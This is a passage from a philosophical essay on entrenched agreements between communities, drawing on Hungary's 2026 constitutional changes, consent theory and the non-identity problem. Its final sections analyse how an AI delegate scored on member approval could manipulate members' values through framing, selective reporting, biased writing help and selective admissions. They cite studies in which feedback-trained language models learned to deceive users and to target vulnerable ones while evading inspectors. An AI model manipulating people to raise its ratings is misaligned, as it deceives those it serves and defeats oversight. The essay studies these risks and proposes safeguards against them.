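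The Venice Commission objected in 2011 that later elections would matter less as more policy moved beyond the reach of a simple majority. It accepted higher thresholds for basic rights, judicial guarantees and parliamentary procedure, but said cultural, religious and moral policies should not be cemented in cardinal laws, according to the Council of Europe's *Hungary*. This seems to count against the deal over the moon, which entrenches a moral view. But A gave B something in return, whereas Fidesz could entrench its preferences without trading anything for anyone's agreement.

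In April 2026 a new party, Tisza, won 141 of the 199 seats in Hungary's parliament with 53% of the vote, according to ConstitutionNet's *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy*. It needed eight fewer to amend the constitution. Fidesz had made the electoral system more favourable to the largest party because it expected to remain the largest. That system now gave Fidesz's opponents the power to undo its work.

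Tisza used that power quickly. In July parliament adopted a constitutional amendment by 139 votes to 6, with Fidesz and its ally absent (Világgazdaság, *Döntött az Alkotmánybíróság*, 2026). *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power* (Gizińska, 2026) reports that about 35 areas had required cardinal laws, which need a two-thirds vote. The amendment removed that requirement for tax policy, public finances, state assets and farmland sales, but kept it for subjects the government considered essential to a stable constitutional democracy, such as voting rights.

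The same amendment ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected to serve until 2029. Xinhua's *Hungarian president signs constitutional amendment ending own mandate* (2026) reports that he signed it, saying he had no constitutional means of acting against it. Fidesz then asked the Constitutional Court to intervene. In August the court replied that it could review only the procedure for passing an amendment, not its content. Infostart's *Ezért nem semmisíthette meg az Alkotmánybíróság az alaptörvény-módosítást* (2026) notes that Fidesz's two-thirds majority had written that limit into the constitution in 2013.

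Human rights groups supported the aim of restoring the rule of law but warned that any future two-thirds majority could now remove officials it disliked. The government calls the amendment transitional. In December it published a draft law under which a 40-member body would comment on a new constitution and voters would confirm it in a referendum, according to Portfolio's *Nyilvános az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló társadalmi egyeztetés* (2026). Tisza also plans a more proportional electoral system, so that one party is less likely to win two thirds of the seats again. Topky's *Čaká Maďarsko veľká zmena?* reports a two-year target for this.

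Bakó concludes that the two-thirds rule never guaranteed compromise, because one party could reach two-thirds alone. The rule also gave a tax rule and a president's term the same protection, and both lost it on the same day. This is a good reason for A and B to count members directly, since 53% of voters would not have met a two-thirds requirement. They should also set different requirements for amending different terms, so that one unusual vote can't make all of them open to change.

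*Continuity with Deficiencies*, written soon after Hungary's constitution passed in 2011, warned of a constitutional crisis whenever a government lacked the votes to amend it. Tisza won by a landslide in 2026, so that warning was not tested against a government with only a simple majority.

### Whether one legislature may bind the next

Fidesz had the two-thirds majority that it required of others, but American lawyers have argued about whether an ordinary majority may pass a law that a later majority can't repeal. The traditional rule is that it may not. In *Legislative Entrenchment*, Posner and Vermeule (2002) want courts to abandon that rule and let legislatures bind their successors within whatever other limits the constitution sets. They argue that legislatures routinely constrain their successors, by borrowing money for example, and that entrenching a statute is not different enough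 to justify a ban.

*Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013) quotes an opposing argument by the law professors John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport. They argue that a Senate rule forbidding tax increases would work exactly like a constitutional ban if it bound later senators. A legislature can't create such a ban alone, because the constitution can change only through Article V, which requires much broader agreement.

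This objection is strong in American law, but A and B have no Article V. The more general worry is that a narrow majority could demand far more agreement from its successors than it reached itself, as in Elster's imagined assembly. B's signers would do this if 205 of its 400 members approved a deal that later members could leave only with 75% approval. McGinnis and Rappaport later proposed *symmetric entrenchment*, under which a measure that needs a supermajority to repeal should also need one to pass. B could follow this rule by requiring three quarters of its present members to approve any term that would take three quarters of later members to repeal.

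Symmetry wouldn't satisfy someone born into B who never voted. It also doesn't cover entrenchment that needs no special voting rule, such as redrawing electoral districts or restricting who can vote. Levinson and Sachs (2015) call this *functional* entrenchment and question why the law should police formal entrenchment so much more strictly than functional entrenchment. Their argument gives some support to Posner and Vermeule, and also to defenders of the deal, since settling the moon would bind later members even without any clause.

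### Changing what the words mean

Rigid constitutions often remain workable because judges and officials interpret the same words in new ways. In the United States, new rules of supreme law can emerge and become entrenched without formal amendment, as many scholars cited in *The Puzzles and Possibilities of Article V* have emphasized. From the late 1930s, for example, the Supreme Court interpreted Congress's power over interstate commerce much more broadly, which allowed the kinds of national economic laws that earlier judges had struck down.

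An AI enforcer could remove this flexibility if its only goal were to apply the words as the signers understood them. Suppose that in year 40 nearly everyone in A would accept a small telescope on the moon, but recorded interviews show that the founders meant to exclude one. A human court might decide that "untouched" now allows the telescope, while such an enforcer would disable it. People can replace a constitution that has become too rigid, but the communities could replace the deal only if the enforcer accepted their authority to do so.

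But the parties could tell the AI to follow the purpose of the deal rather than enforce it literally, or to ask the members of both communities when a word becomes unclear. It might reinterpret terms more readily than a court, since it could easily consult everyone. B could also use reinterpretation to gradually escape its promise. After a telescope, B might ask for a repair station and then for housing for the repair crew, and each step could look like a reasonable reading of the last.

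Following the text doesn't necessarily protect the existing order, either. Hungary's Constitutional Court checked only the procedure and let the president's removal stand. Népszava's *Mindegyik Fidesz-beadványt elutasította az Alkotmánybíróság, Baka András elfoglalhatja Magyarország köztársasági elnöki székét* reports that Judge Ildikó Marosi wrote that the real limit on a two-thirds majority is constitutional culture as well as legal rules. An enforcer that only counted votes would also have approved the removal.

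A deal with a strict enforcer therefore needs an easier amendment rule than one enforced by a human court. A and B could keep the original meaning of "untouched" and allow small exceptions by a simple majority in each community, with an agreed limit on their total area. Reducing the protected area itself could require A to approve it twice, several years apart. The enforcer would have to treat both procedures as part of the deal from the beginning, because by year 40 it might be too late to teach the enforcer to accept them.

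## Consent, exit and children born into a deal

An amendment rule lets B's members change the deal together, but it doesn't help a member who wants out and loses the vote. Suppose Ines is born into B in year 19, to parents who met while building one of the nearby projects. In year 40, at 21, she wants to live on the protected part of the moon. That year, a 35-year-old man from outside both communities joins B. He has read the deal and signed a promise to keep it, and he could have gone elsewhere. It seems fair to hold him to the terms, but it is much less clear what Ines has agreed to.

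### Consent by staying

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) holds that people must keep their own promises, but that a father "cannot, by any compact whatsoever, bind his children or posterity". In Locke's view, a child is born a subject of no government and may choose one on reaching adulthood. He thinks we overlook this choice because people make it one at a time as they come of age.

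Locke distinguishes two kinds of consent. *Express consent* is an open promise to join, and it makes someone a member for life unless the government is dissolved or releases them. *Tacit consent* comes from enjoying any part of a government's territory, whether by owning land, lodging there for a week or travelling on a road. It obliges people to obey the laws only while they do so. Madison also relied on tacit assent, to justify majority rule, but Locke lets people end their tacit consent by giving up what they hold. They may then join another community or start one in any place that is "free and unpossessed".

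Locke also allows a father to attach conditions to the property he leaves. B's signers could use this to require anyone who uses the nearby projects to stay off the protected 60%. The condition would be reasonable, since B got the projects by promising to leave that area alone, and it would bind Ines for as long as she used them. If she gave them up, she could argue that an empty moon is the kind of free and unpossessed place Locke had in mind. A would reply that B had received the projects in exchange for keeping the moon empty.

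The man who signed would be bound for life, even if he changed his mind at 60. That seems too harsh, and it would give newcomers a good reason never to sign.

David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, replies that staying shows consent only if people think the matter depends on their choice. Most people born under a government believe they owe it allegiance by birth. A poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives on small daily wages also can't freely choose to leave. Hume compares him to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep. The man doesn't consent to the captain's authority by staying aboard, because he could leave only by leaping into the ocean. In Hume's view, the truest tacit consent comes from a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its laws, much like B's new member.

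Ines may find it easier to leave B than the peasant would to leave his country. But leaving B wouldn't release her from the restriction. If it did, all 700 members could leave one by one, call themselves C and settle the moon. The restriction therefore has to cover people outside B as well, and if it does, her staying in B is no evidence that she accepts it.

Hume thinks people can have a duty to obey a government they never consented to. He argues that this duty has the same basis as the duty to keep a promise, because society couldn't survive without either. On this view, Ines has some reason to respect deals between communities whether or not she agreed to them, since everyone gains from living where such deals hold. This is a good argument for keeping deals in general, but a weaker one for keeping any particular clause. B would survive if it bought its way out of the 60%, and Ines would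 have little reason to respect a restriction that no longer benefited anyone.

### Schooling and the open future

Ines spent her first 21 years in B and could not choose otherwise. In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have some rights "in trust". Children can't exercise these rights until they are adults, but other people can violate these rights in advance by closing off the children's choices. For example, parents who leave a child unable to live outside their faith have interfered with her religious freedom before she is old enough to exercise it.

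*A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (Bandman, 2001) treats *Wisconsin v. Yoder* as a test case for this right. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Jonas Yoder and two other fathers, from Amish communities that live apart from modern society, refused to send their children, aged 14 and 15, to school after the eighth grade (opinions reprinted by Teaching American History). In 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled for the parents because their religious freedom outweighed the state's interest in schooling beyond that grade (National Constitution Center).

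According to Oyez Oyez Oh Yay, Chief Justice Warren Burger pointed to records showing that most Amish children became self-sufficient, law-abiding adults. Justice William Douglas dissented in part, accepting the result for Frieda Yoder, who had testified about her own views, but not for the children who had not been asked about theirs. *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)* (Foster, 2009) quotes his view that children have "constitutionally protectible interests" of their own and notes that three colleagues explicitly disagreed.

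Under Feinberg's test, the court needed to know whether losing up to two years of school would leave the children unable to choose another life. Burger's records are good evidence that an Amish education prepares people for Amish life, but weaker evidence of how well someone with that education would manage elsewhere. Asking the children, as Douglas wanted, would help only partly, because a 14-year-old may sincerely prefer the only life she knows.

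It is also hard to say how open a child's future has to be, since every upbringing closes off some choices. In *No right to an open future*, Millum finds no compelling argument for a distinct right to an open future. He thinks the justified claims people make in the name of that right can rest on children's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights.

Children in communities A and B have a strong interest in learning how the other community lives, why it disagrees about the moon, and how to earn a living outside their own. A total ban on seeking converts could prevent them from learning these things if it kept B's speakers out of A's schools. The pact should therefore exempt education, even though A would probably lose some children to B.

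### Whether a right to leave is enough

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas thinks that a liberal society can let communities run themselves as long as people may leave them. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2021) explains the metaphor in the title of his book *The Liberal Archipelago*, in which society is a sea and its associations are islands. Each island sets its own rules, and either dissenters leave or the group excludes them. The society is liberal because people can form islands and move between them, even if some islands are thoroughly illiberal.

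On Kukathas's view, A may teach its members to revere an empty moon and enforce its rules on them, provided it doesn't stop anyone from leaving. This lets people live by their conscience even if they never freely chose their beliefs, and no outside authority has to decide whether such reverence is a reasonable way to raise a child.

Susan Moller Okin, another political theorist, answered in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that a right of exit has to be realistic. She was mainly concerned with women in groups that treat them as subordinate. Such groups may give girls less schooling, marry them young and teach them to put obedience first, so those who most need to leave are the least able to. Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, similarly argue that people need the capability to leave as well as freedom from coercion when they try.

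Money and schooling can't remove every obstacle to leaving. Kukathas (2012), in *Exit, freedom, and gender*, quotes an 1899 letter by Raden Adjeng Kartini, a young Javanese woman who wrote that she could break with old traditions if not for her love for the people who gave her life. No community could compensate her for losing them, but a community could promise not to make members shun relatives who left.

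Okin's position raises the question of who decides whether exit is realistic. In *Varied Moral World*, Parekh thinks she would generally deny minority communities group rights until they had reformed themselves, which he calls impractical and dangerous. If A could make binding deals only after proving that it treated all its members equally, B might challenge A's record whenever it wanted to escape a promise. It would be safer to check whether people can leave, and to give those who can't a remedy against A without cancelling B's obligation.

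### What leavers take with them

Hutterites are a Christian group who live in colonies and own property in common. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), two expelled members sued for a share of their colony's assets, and the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against them. Judge Thurlow applied that decision in a later tax case, treating colony members as entitled to subsistence but not to profits. Someone could therefore work for a colony for thirty years and leave with nothing. Halley's *Culture Constrains* reports that the philosopher Will Kymlicka concluded that this form of common ownership conflicts with individual autonomy.

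Canadian courts give members some procedural protection. After a colony expelled members without letting them respond, the Supreme Court said in 1992 that judges may act when civil or property rights are at stake, according to Alexi's *The courts may not intervene in religious matters*. But a fair hearing doesn't help a member much if losing still means leaving with nothing.

Giving each leaver a proportionate share instead can destroy the common project. Suppose A's 600 members pool one unit each and invest the money at 5%. The income of 30 units a year pays for monitoring the protected part of the moon. Suppose also that the members' losses from leaving would be spread evenly from 0 to 0.18 units a year. Belonging is then worth 54 units a year to them in total, well above the 30 spent on monitoring.

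If each leaver takes one unit and *n* members remain, staying costs each of them 30/*n* a year. This is the income they could have earned on their own unit, plus an equal share of the shortfall the leavers create. At first staying costs 0.05, so the members who value belonging at less than that, about 167 of them, leave. The cost for the remaining 433 rises to 0.069, and another 64 leave. The rest leave over the next six rounds.

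| What each leaver takes | Members who remain |
|---|---|
| One unit | 0 |
| Half a unit | 500 |
| Nothing | 600 |

If each leaver takes half a unit, staying costs 15/*n*, and departures stop after 100 people have left. If leavers take nothing, the fund stays intact, but people whose homes and savings all belong to A may stay because they can't afford to leave.

It would be better to pay every member a starting sum at 21, whether they stay or leave. Members would then gain no money by leaving, so one departure wouldn't set off others, and young people who left would have something to live on. A would have to raise more money at the start and keep it separate from the monitoring fund. A should also keep the protected area out of these shares. If each person who left could release B from a six-hundredth of the protection, 300 departures would open half the area to settlement.

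Charging individuals to leave would make matters worse. An exit fee makes sense for B as a whole, because B made a promise and received something for it, but Ines did not make that promise.

### People who owe their existence to the deal

Ines might say the deal harmed her by closing most of the moon. Parfit's *non-identity problem* makes this complaint harder to state. Which person is born depends on who the parents are and exactly when they conceive. If A had kept its veto, the project where her parents met would never have gone ahead, and she would almost certainly never have been born. If her life is worth living, it is hard to see how the deal left her worse off.

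The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* traces the problem to the intuition that what is bad must be bad for someone. In Parfit's example, a community uses up its natural resources, so people live slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterwards. But those later people would not have existed if the community had conserved its resources. In Gregory Kavka's example, which is closer to a binding deal, a couple agrees, for $50,000, to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave. The child has a life worth living and would not exist without the contract, yet the couple's choice seems outrageous.

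Some philosophers accept that such choices aren't wrong. David Boonin suggests that we think otherwise because we confuse these unusual cases with ordinary ones, where a low quality of life is a sign that someone has made a person worse off. But even with that distinction clearly in mind, it is hard to believe that the choice isn't wrong in the case of the slave child.

Others drop the intuition and compare how well people's lives go, whoever those people are. On this view, the deal is wrong if the people who would have existed without it would have had better lives. This explains why depletion is wrong, but it doesn't give Ines a complaint of her own. The simplest version of the view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, also leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one that flourishes.

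A third answer is that an act can violate someone's rights without making him worse off. An airline that refuses to sell someone a ticket because of his race violates his rights, even if the plane then crashes and the refusal saves his life. Similarly, the couple may violate the child's right not to be a slave. Parfit objected that people who are glad to be alive may in effect have waived such a right. Some philosophers avoid this objection by saying that the couple wrongfully exploit the child. The same could be true of B's signers if they took the projects for themselves and left nearly all the restraint to their successors.

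One could also say that the choice harms whoever fits a description, such as "the couple's child", because one possible child would fare worse than another. Parfit doubted that this explains the wrong done to the actual child. The idea works better for a delegate, which can owe a duty to "B's members in year 40" without knowing who they will be, much as a trustee can manage a fund for unborn grandchildren.

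The non-identity problem also applies only to part of the dispute. A girl who was five at the signing would exist with or without the deal, so she can complain that it made her worse off. Even if Ines can't complain about the signing, she can complain about enforcement, because by year 40 she exists and lifting the restriction would make her better off.

Defenders who rely on the non-identity problem also weaken their best argument, which is Madison's view that later people owe something for the improvements they inherit. If Ines would not have existed without the deal, the projects haven't made her better off than she would otherwise have been, unless existence itself counts as a benefit. Defenders can still point out, as Locke would, that she is using the projects now.

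### When a later member is bound

Consent can justify quite demanding terms if people have real alternatives. Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (6)* (2004) discusses the philosopher Michael Otsuka's argument that even hierarchical societies would be legitimate if their members had viable ways to leave or had voluntarily agreed to the rules. B could try to give Ines that kind of choice by teaching her the terms of the deal and the arguments against them, paying her starting sum, and making sure that another community would accept her. At 21 it would ask her openly whether she accepts the deal. If she refused, she would have to give up the nearby projects but would keep her savings and contact with her family.

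If she accepts on those conditions, a follower of Locke can say her promise binds her. Hume's objection to tacit consent no longer applies, since she knows the choice is hers, and Hume would also have reason to hold her to the deal if it still benefits people now alive. Her promise should last for a fixed term, perhaps ten years, before B asks her again, because Locke's lifelong commitment makes too little allowance for a change of mind.

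If she refuses, she can leave B and give up the projects, but she still can't settle the protected part of the moon. Nobody could then claim she had consented to the restriction. A would have to justify the restriction by what A gave up and by the importance of keeping such deals, and could do so only while someone still wanted the moon left empty. Hume might accept that justification, but a strict consent theorist would not.

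## When the delegate influences the values of its own members

B could teach Ines the terms of the deal and ask her at 21 whether she accepts them. B's AI delegate might do much of the teaching and record her answer. If B rewards the delegate when members approve of the deal, the delegate can earn the reward by improving the terms or by changing what members think of them.

### The cheaper way to win approval

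Suppose B scores its delegate by the average rating B's members give the deal in year 40, on a scale from 0 to 100, minus one point for each unit of B's money the delegate spends. If the delegate does nothing, the rating will be 45. It could raise the rating to 60 by paying A 12 units for permission to settle another tenth of the moon, or to 55 by spending 1 unit on changing how it talks about the deal.

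| What the delegate does | Average rating | Units spent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Renegotiates | 60 | 12 | 48 |
| Nudges members | 55 | 1 | 54 |
| Both | 70 | 13 | 57 |

Members would prefer the new terms, but nudging scores better than renegotiating. The last row is based on the assumption that the two effects add up. If they do, nudging adds 9 points whether or not the delegate also renegotiates. An inspector who catches one nudge in four would need a penalty of more than 36 points to outweigh that gain.

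The ten-point nudge is an assumption. Nudging beats renegotiating here if it moves the rating by more than 4 points. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a single conversation still had an effect of about 2 points after ten months, so a delegate that talked to members every day might move the rating by more than 4 points if such effects add up.

The delegate can end up manipulating members without anyone intending it. If its training favours whatever it said before ratings rose, it can drift into flattering descriptions of the deal. A politician who tries to anticipate voters' later approval has a similar incentive but, unlike the delegate, can't talk privately with every voter each evening.

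### Whose values keep the score

B might try to fix this by changing whose values determine the score. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show why this is difficult. The usual mathematical model of an AI system's decisions, a Markov decision process, has a set of states, a set of actions, and a reward for each step. The reward function stays the same throughout. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on θ, a person's "cognitive state", which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The chance of moving to a new situation s and a new cognitive state θ is

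T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ),

so the AI's action aₜ can change the person as well as the world. The AI's total score over H steps is the sum of R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), and someone has to decide which θ to use. It could be the person's initial state θ₀, their current state θₜ at each step, or their final state.

In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Each showing scores −100 under Bob's original values and +100 under his new ones, and showing him nothing scores zero. The scores for T showings in a row are as follows.

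| Values used for scoring | Total score | When the AI shows the theories |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | −100T | Never |
| Current | 100(T − 2) | When T is more than 2 |
| Final | 100T | Always |

Judging by Bob's final values gives the AI the most freedom to manipulate him, because his original objection isn't counted at all. B's year-40 approval score uses final values. Judging by his current values at each moment counts the objection once, but his later enthusiasm soon outweighs it.

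Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two possible sets of values and no way back from the second. If the person's average reward per step can be higher after the change than is possible without it, scoring by current values will favour the change once the AI plans far enough ahead. A permanent deal gives a delegate a reason to plan very far ahead. A shorter horizon removes some of these incentives but creates others, as when a recommender system uses clickbait to gain clicks today and loses users' trust later.

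Initial values look safest in the table only because Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he starts out as a believer, the AI keeps him believing, and if he recovers, it draws him back. A's delegate would have the same incentive if A scored it by the founders' values. Later members might release B from its promise, which the founders would have hated, so the delegate would do best by making sure that members kept revering the empty moon.

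Scoring an AI by people's initial values can also push them away from those values. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI scored by that ambition encourages him to become one, but living as a poet makes him averse to it. The AI keeps encouraging him anyway, and he loses 10 at every step by his new values.

Two other options resemble positions on whom the delegate should serve. One scores the AI by a single privileged set of values, and Carroll and colleagues count Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as an example. The other uses the values people would have developed if the AI had done nothing, which is much like serving projected members under a forecast that excludes the delegate. Derek's case is a problem for both options because an AI can satisfy a chosen set of values by moving people away from those values.

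In all, the paper compares eight ways of scoring and finds that each either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious lets an AI system follow a policy π only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing)

for every θ that the person could reach, where EU_θ is the expected total by the values in θ. This rules out manipulating Bob. But some of B's possible members would revere the moon and others would feel a duty to settle it, so B's delegate could hardly do anything about the moon that satisfied them all.

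Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model to the combined preferences of a group. A community's values also change when people join or leave, which complicates this extension.

### How a delegate could change its members

The simplest method is to choose what members hear. B's delegate could report on the nearby projects every week and mention the moon only when someone asked, without making a false statement. Members who were unsure might then rely on its judgement. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants decided whether a group of twelve faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer on about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed with them and on 0.3% of those where it agreed. People presumably hold their values more firmly than their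 guesses about faces, but few of B's members will have a firm opinion on every clause.

The delegate can also influence members through how it words its questions about what they want, even when the questions contain nothing false. Members will probably be more supportive of the promise if asked "Do you still support the promise that got us the nearby projects?" than if asked "Should B stay shut out of most of the moon?"

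An AI system can also fill gaps in a member's answers with its own assumptions. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents interview people and then deliberate for them. Some opinions came from an interview on the topic, and others came from what the agent already remembered about its user. Opinions in the same deliberation were more alike when agents wrote them from memory, with an average similarity of 0.745 on a scale with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.649 for those from topic interviews. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase.

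Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the people who sat for one may have been unusual. Still, the pattern suggests that the model's own view of a topic may replace the user's. Few users would have noticed, since only 8 of the 91 who submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform ever revised one. If B assumed that members who didn't object had approved, most of the people it counted as approving would not have looked.

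Help with writing may influence people more than it seems to. Patricia Waldron's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those whose AI assistant was biased towards one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side as people who wrote without AI.

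*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two later experiments by Jakesch, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 participants in all. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardized testing in schools. As they typed, some received suggestions in favour of testing, which they could accept with the tab key. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's side than those of people who wrote alone. Even the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions shifted. People who only read a list of the same arguments before writing shifted less than those who received suggestions.

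The second experiment measured 1,097 people's opinions on topics such as the death penalty and fracking, weeks before they wrote. The opinions of those who used the biased assistant moved towards its side, while the control group's didn't move. About three-quarters of the people who received AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

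Half a point is an eighth of the scale's range, which is a lot for one short essay. But the team measured opinions soon after the writing, so the shift may not last.

Interviews with 19 users of an opinionated assistant may help to explain the effect. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that these users moved from recalling their own ideas to judging and developing the AI's. So a member of B who asked the delegate to help draft a complaint about the moon might end up with a milder complaint and a milder opinion.

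Drafting help can also mislead readers. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) compares how readers perceived the same writers through their own words and through AI-assisted text. It finds that the AI-assisted text distorted readers' perceptions even though the writers had edited and approved it. If B's members mostly wrote to one another through the delegate, each might think the others were happier with the deal than they really were.

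The delegate could also raise the average rating without changing anyone's mind, if it handled applications to join B. If 100 members who rate the deal at 10 leave and 100 newcomers who rate it at 80 replace them, the average across 700 members rises from 45 to 55, as much as it did with the nudge. The delegate would only have to answer enthusiastic applicants promptly and be slow to help members who were thinking of leaving.

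### Training models on approval

A delegate could do any of this even if its designers never instructed it to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training, and trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, it was telling users that failed bookings had succeeded and encouraging people who wanted to abuse drugs.

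In one set of tests, only some of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from hints in their background and treated everyone else properly. In B, 2% would be 14 people. An inspector who read the conversations of 30 randomly chosen members would have about a 54% chance of missing all 14.

Williams and colleagues tried mixing safety examples into the training, and separately used other models to filter out problematic conversations. Both helped in some settings, but the filtering sometimes produced subtler manipulation, and the safety examples improved the model's scores on safety tests without much reducing the harm. The experiment shows that ratings can teach a model to manipulate, but because its users were simulated, it doesn't show how often real people would reward manipulation.

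Real people seem to prefer an AI that agrees with them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One put accuracy above agreement, two were sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree) to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. In separate tests where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accurate version was right 81.9% of the time, the one with no special instructions 59.6%, and the most sycophantic one 8.7%. Yet participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others.

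A community that chose its delegate by members' ratings might therefore reject the candidate most willing to tell them a deal had gone badly. But Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between the versions in how often participants changed their opinions. With about 50 people per version and short conversations, the study could have missed small effects. Even so, a delegate could be good at pleasing people but poor at changing their values, or the reverse.

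### Getting used to a deal without any AI

Members may come to approve of an old deal even if the delegate never tries to influence them. Elster examined this tendency in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster calls a preference *adaptive* when people come to want only what they can get without noticing the change, and he contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want less.

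B's members may adapt in the same way. People who grow up knowing they can never live on most of the moon may say they wouldn't want to.

The religious settlements in Germany suggest how much a change in the law can alter the values of later generations. Spenkuch concluded that most of the sixteenth-century conversions to Protestantism were involuntary, but many of the converts' descendants were presumably sincere Protestants. Their sincerity doesn't show that the princes chose well for them.

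So if B's members rate the deal at 60 in year 40, it may be a good deal, or they may have got used to it. Adapting isn't always a mistake, since someone who stops longing for something they can't have may be happier and find other things worth doing. But because B's members may have adapted, their approval in year 40 is weak evidence that the deal was fair to the people who grew up under it.

### Explaining a deal honestly

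A delegate that avoided all influence would be useless to someone like Ines. She may not know that A once held a veto over the projects where her parents met, or that A gave it up in return for the 60%. If the delegate tells her this and she then finds the deal fairer than she had thought, the delegate has done its job. Her rating could rise by ten points this way or after a nudge, so B can't tell from the size of the change which one happened.

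A better sign is whether the delegate gives the reasons against the deal as fully as the reasons for it. Ines should also hear that the signers took the projects for themselves and left most of the restraint to people who had no vote. If the delegate tells her only about the veto, it has misled her, even though what it said is true. B could also check whether the delegate gives easily persuaded members the same account it gives sceptics. Explanations can reasonably vary with what people already know, but if the delegate mentions doubts about the deal only to sceptics, it is probably trying to win approval.

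Influence may not be honest just because people still accept it after learning how it worked. They may stand by a choice because they have good reasons for it, or because the influence worked. In the writing experiments, telling people about the assistant's bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift in their opinions. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a similar result from a book-choice experiment. After a debriefing about the persuasion, the share of participants who kept the book they had chosen fell by at most about 5 percentage points.

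### Checks on the delegate

Warning labels would be the easiest remedy, but the evidence for them is weak. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner saying that the chatbot was AI made no detectable difference. Banners saying that it might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered trust in it by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but did not significantly change how sure people were that they had been in the right, or how willing they were to make amends. The estimates leave room for a small benefit, but a banner is not worth adding if it makes B's members trust the delegate less without protecting them from its influence.

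B could use one AI system to negotiate and another to inform members. It would judge the negotiator by how well the deal met members' wishes, as collected by somebody else, and the informing system by how well members understood the deal, including whether they could state the best case against it. Neither system would then gain from higher approval. The separation would be weak if both systems ran on the same model, because they would share its biases. Models from rival developers may also share some biases. Rahman and colleagues found that three chatbots all moved people towards personal interests.

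A third party could also collect members' opinions, using questions fixed in year 0 and giving half the members a version with the opposite slant. Members should write their answers before getting any help with the wording. Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he now turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. This would prevent the delegate from influencing members through its questions. But if the delegate had spent forty years changing members' values, an independent survey would accurately measure the changed values.

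To detect such a change, B has to know how members' values would have developed without the delegate. Low and colleagues leave open whether deliberating through AI representatives changes the people represented. If someone changes their mind after reading the statement that the agents agreed on, the cause may be the statement, something they read elsewhere, or growing older. When users edit an opinion, the platform can't tell whether they are correcting the agent's mistake or have changed their view. Low and colleagues suggest asking them which it was, an improvement any delegate could easily make.

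B could get better evidence by choosing 100 of its 700 members at random to use a plain information service instead of the delegate. This is a practical version of how Carroll and colleagues define influence, which compares how a person's values develop with the AI to how they would develop if it did nothing. If members' ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between the two groups' averages would have a margin of error of about 5 points. A ten-point nudge would show up clearly, but a four-point nudge, the size at which nudging starts to compete with renegotiating in the example above, could easily go unnoticed. Even splitting the community in half would only reduce the margin to about 4 points.

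The two groups would also talk to each other, which would spread the delegate's influence to the comparison group and make that influence look smaller than it is. A difference between the groups wouldn't prove manipulation, because members who used the delegate might know more about the deal, so B would have to test what both groups knew. If the delegate's users approved of the deal more but understood it no better, B would have good reason to suspect that the delegate had nudged them.

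Members without the delegate would still have grown up under the deal, so the comparison couldn't show how much everyone had adapted to it. B might learn more by buying A's permission to settle one valley on the moon and asking who wanted to live there. If many members who had called the moon worthless applied, their earlier approval would have reflected what they thought was possible more than what they wanted.
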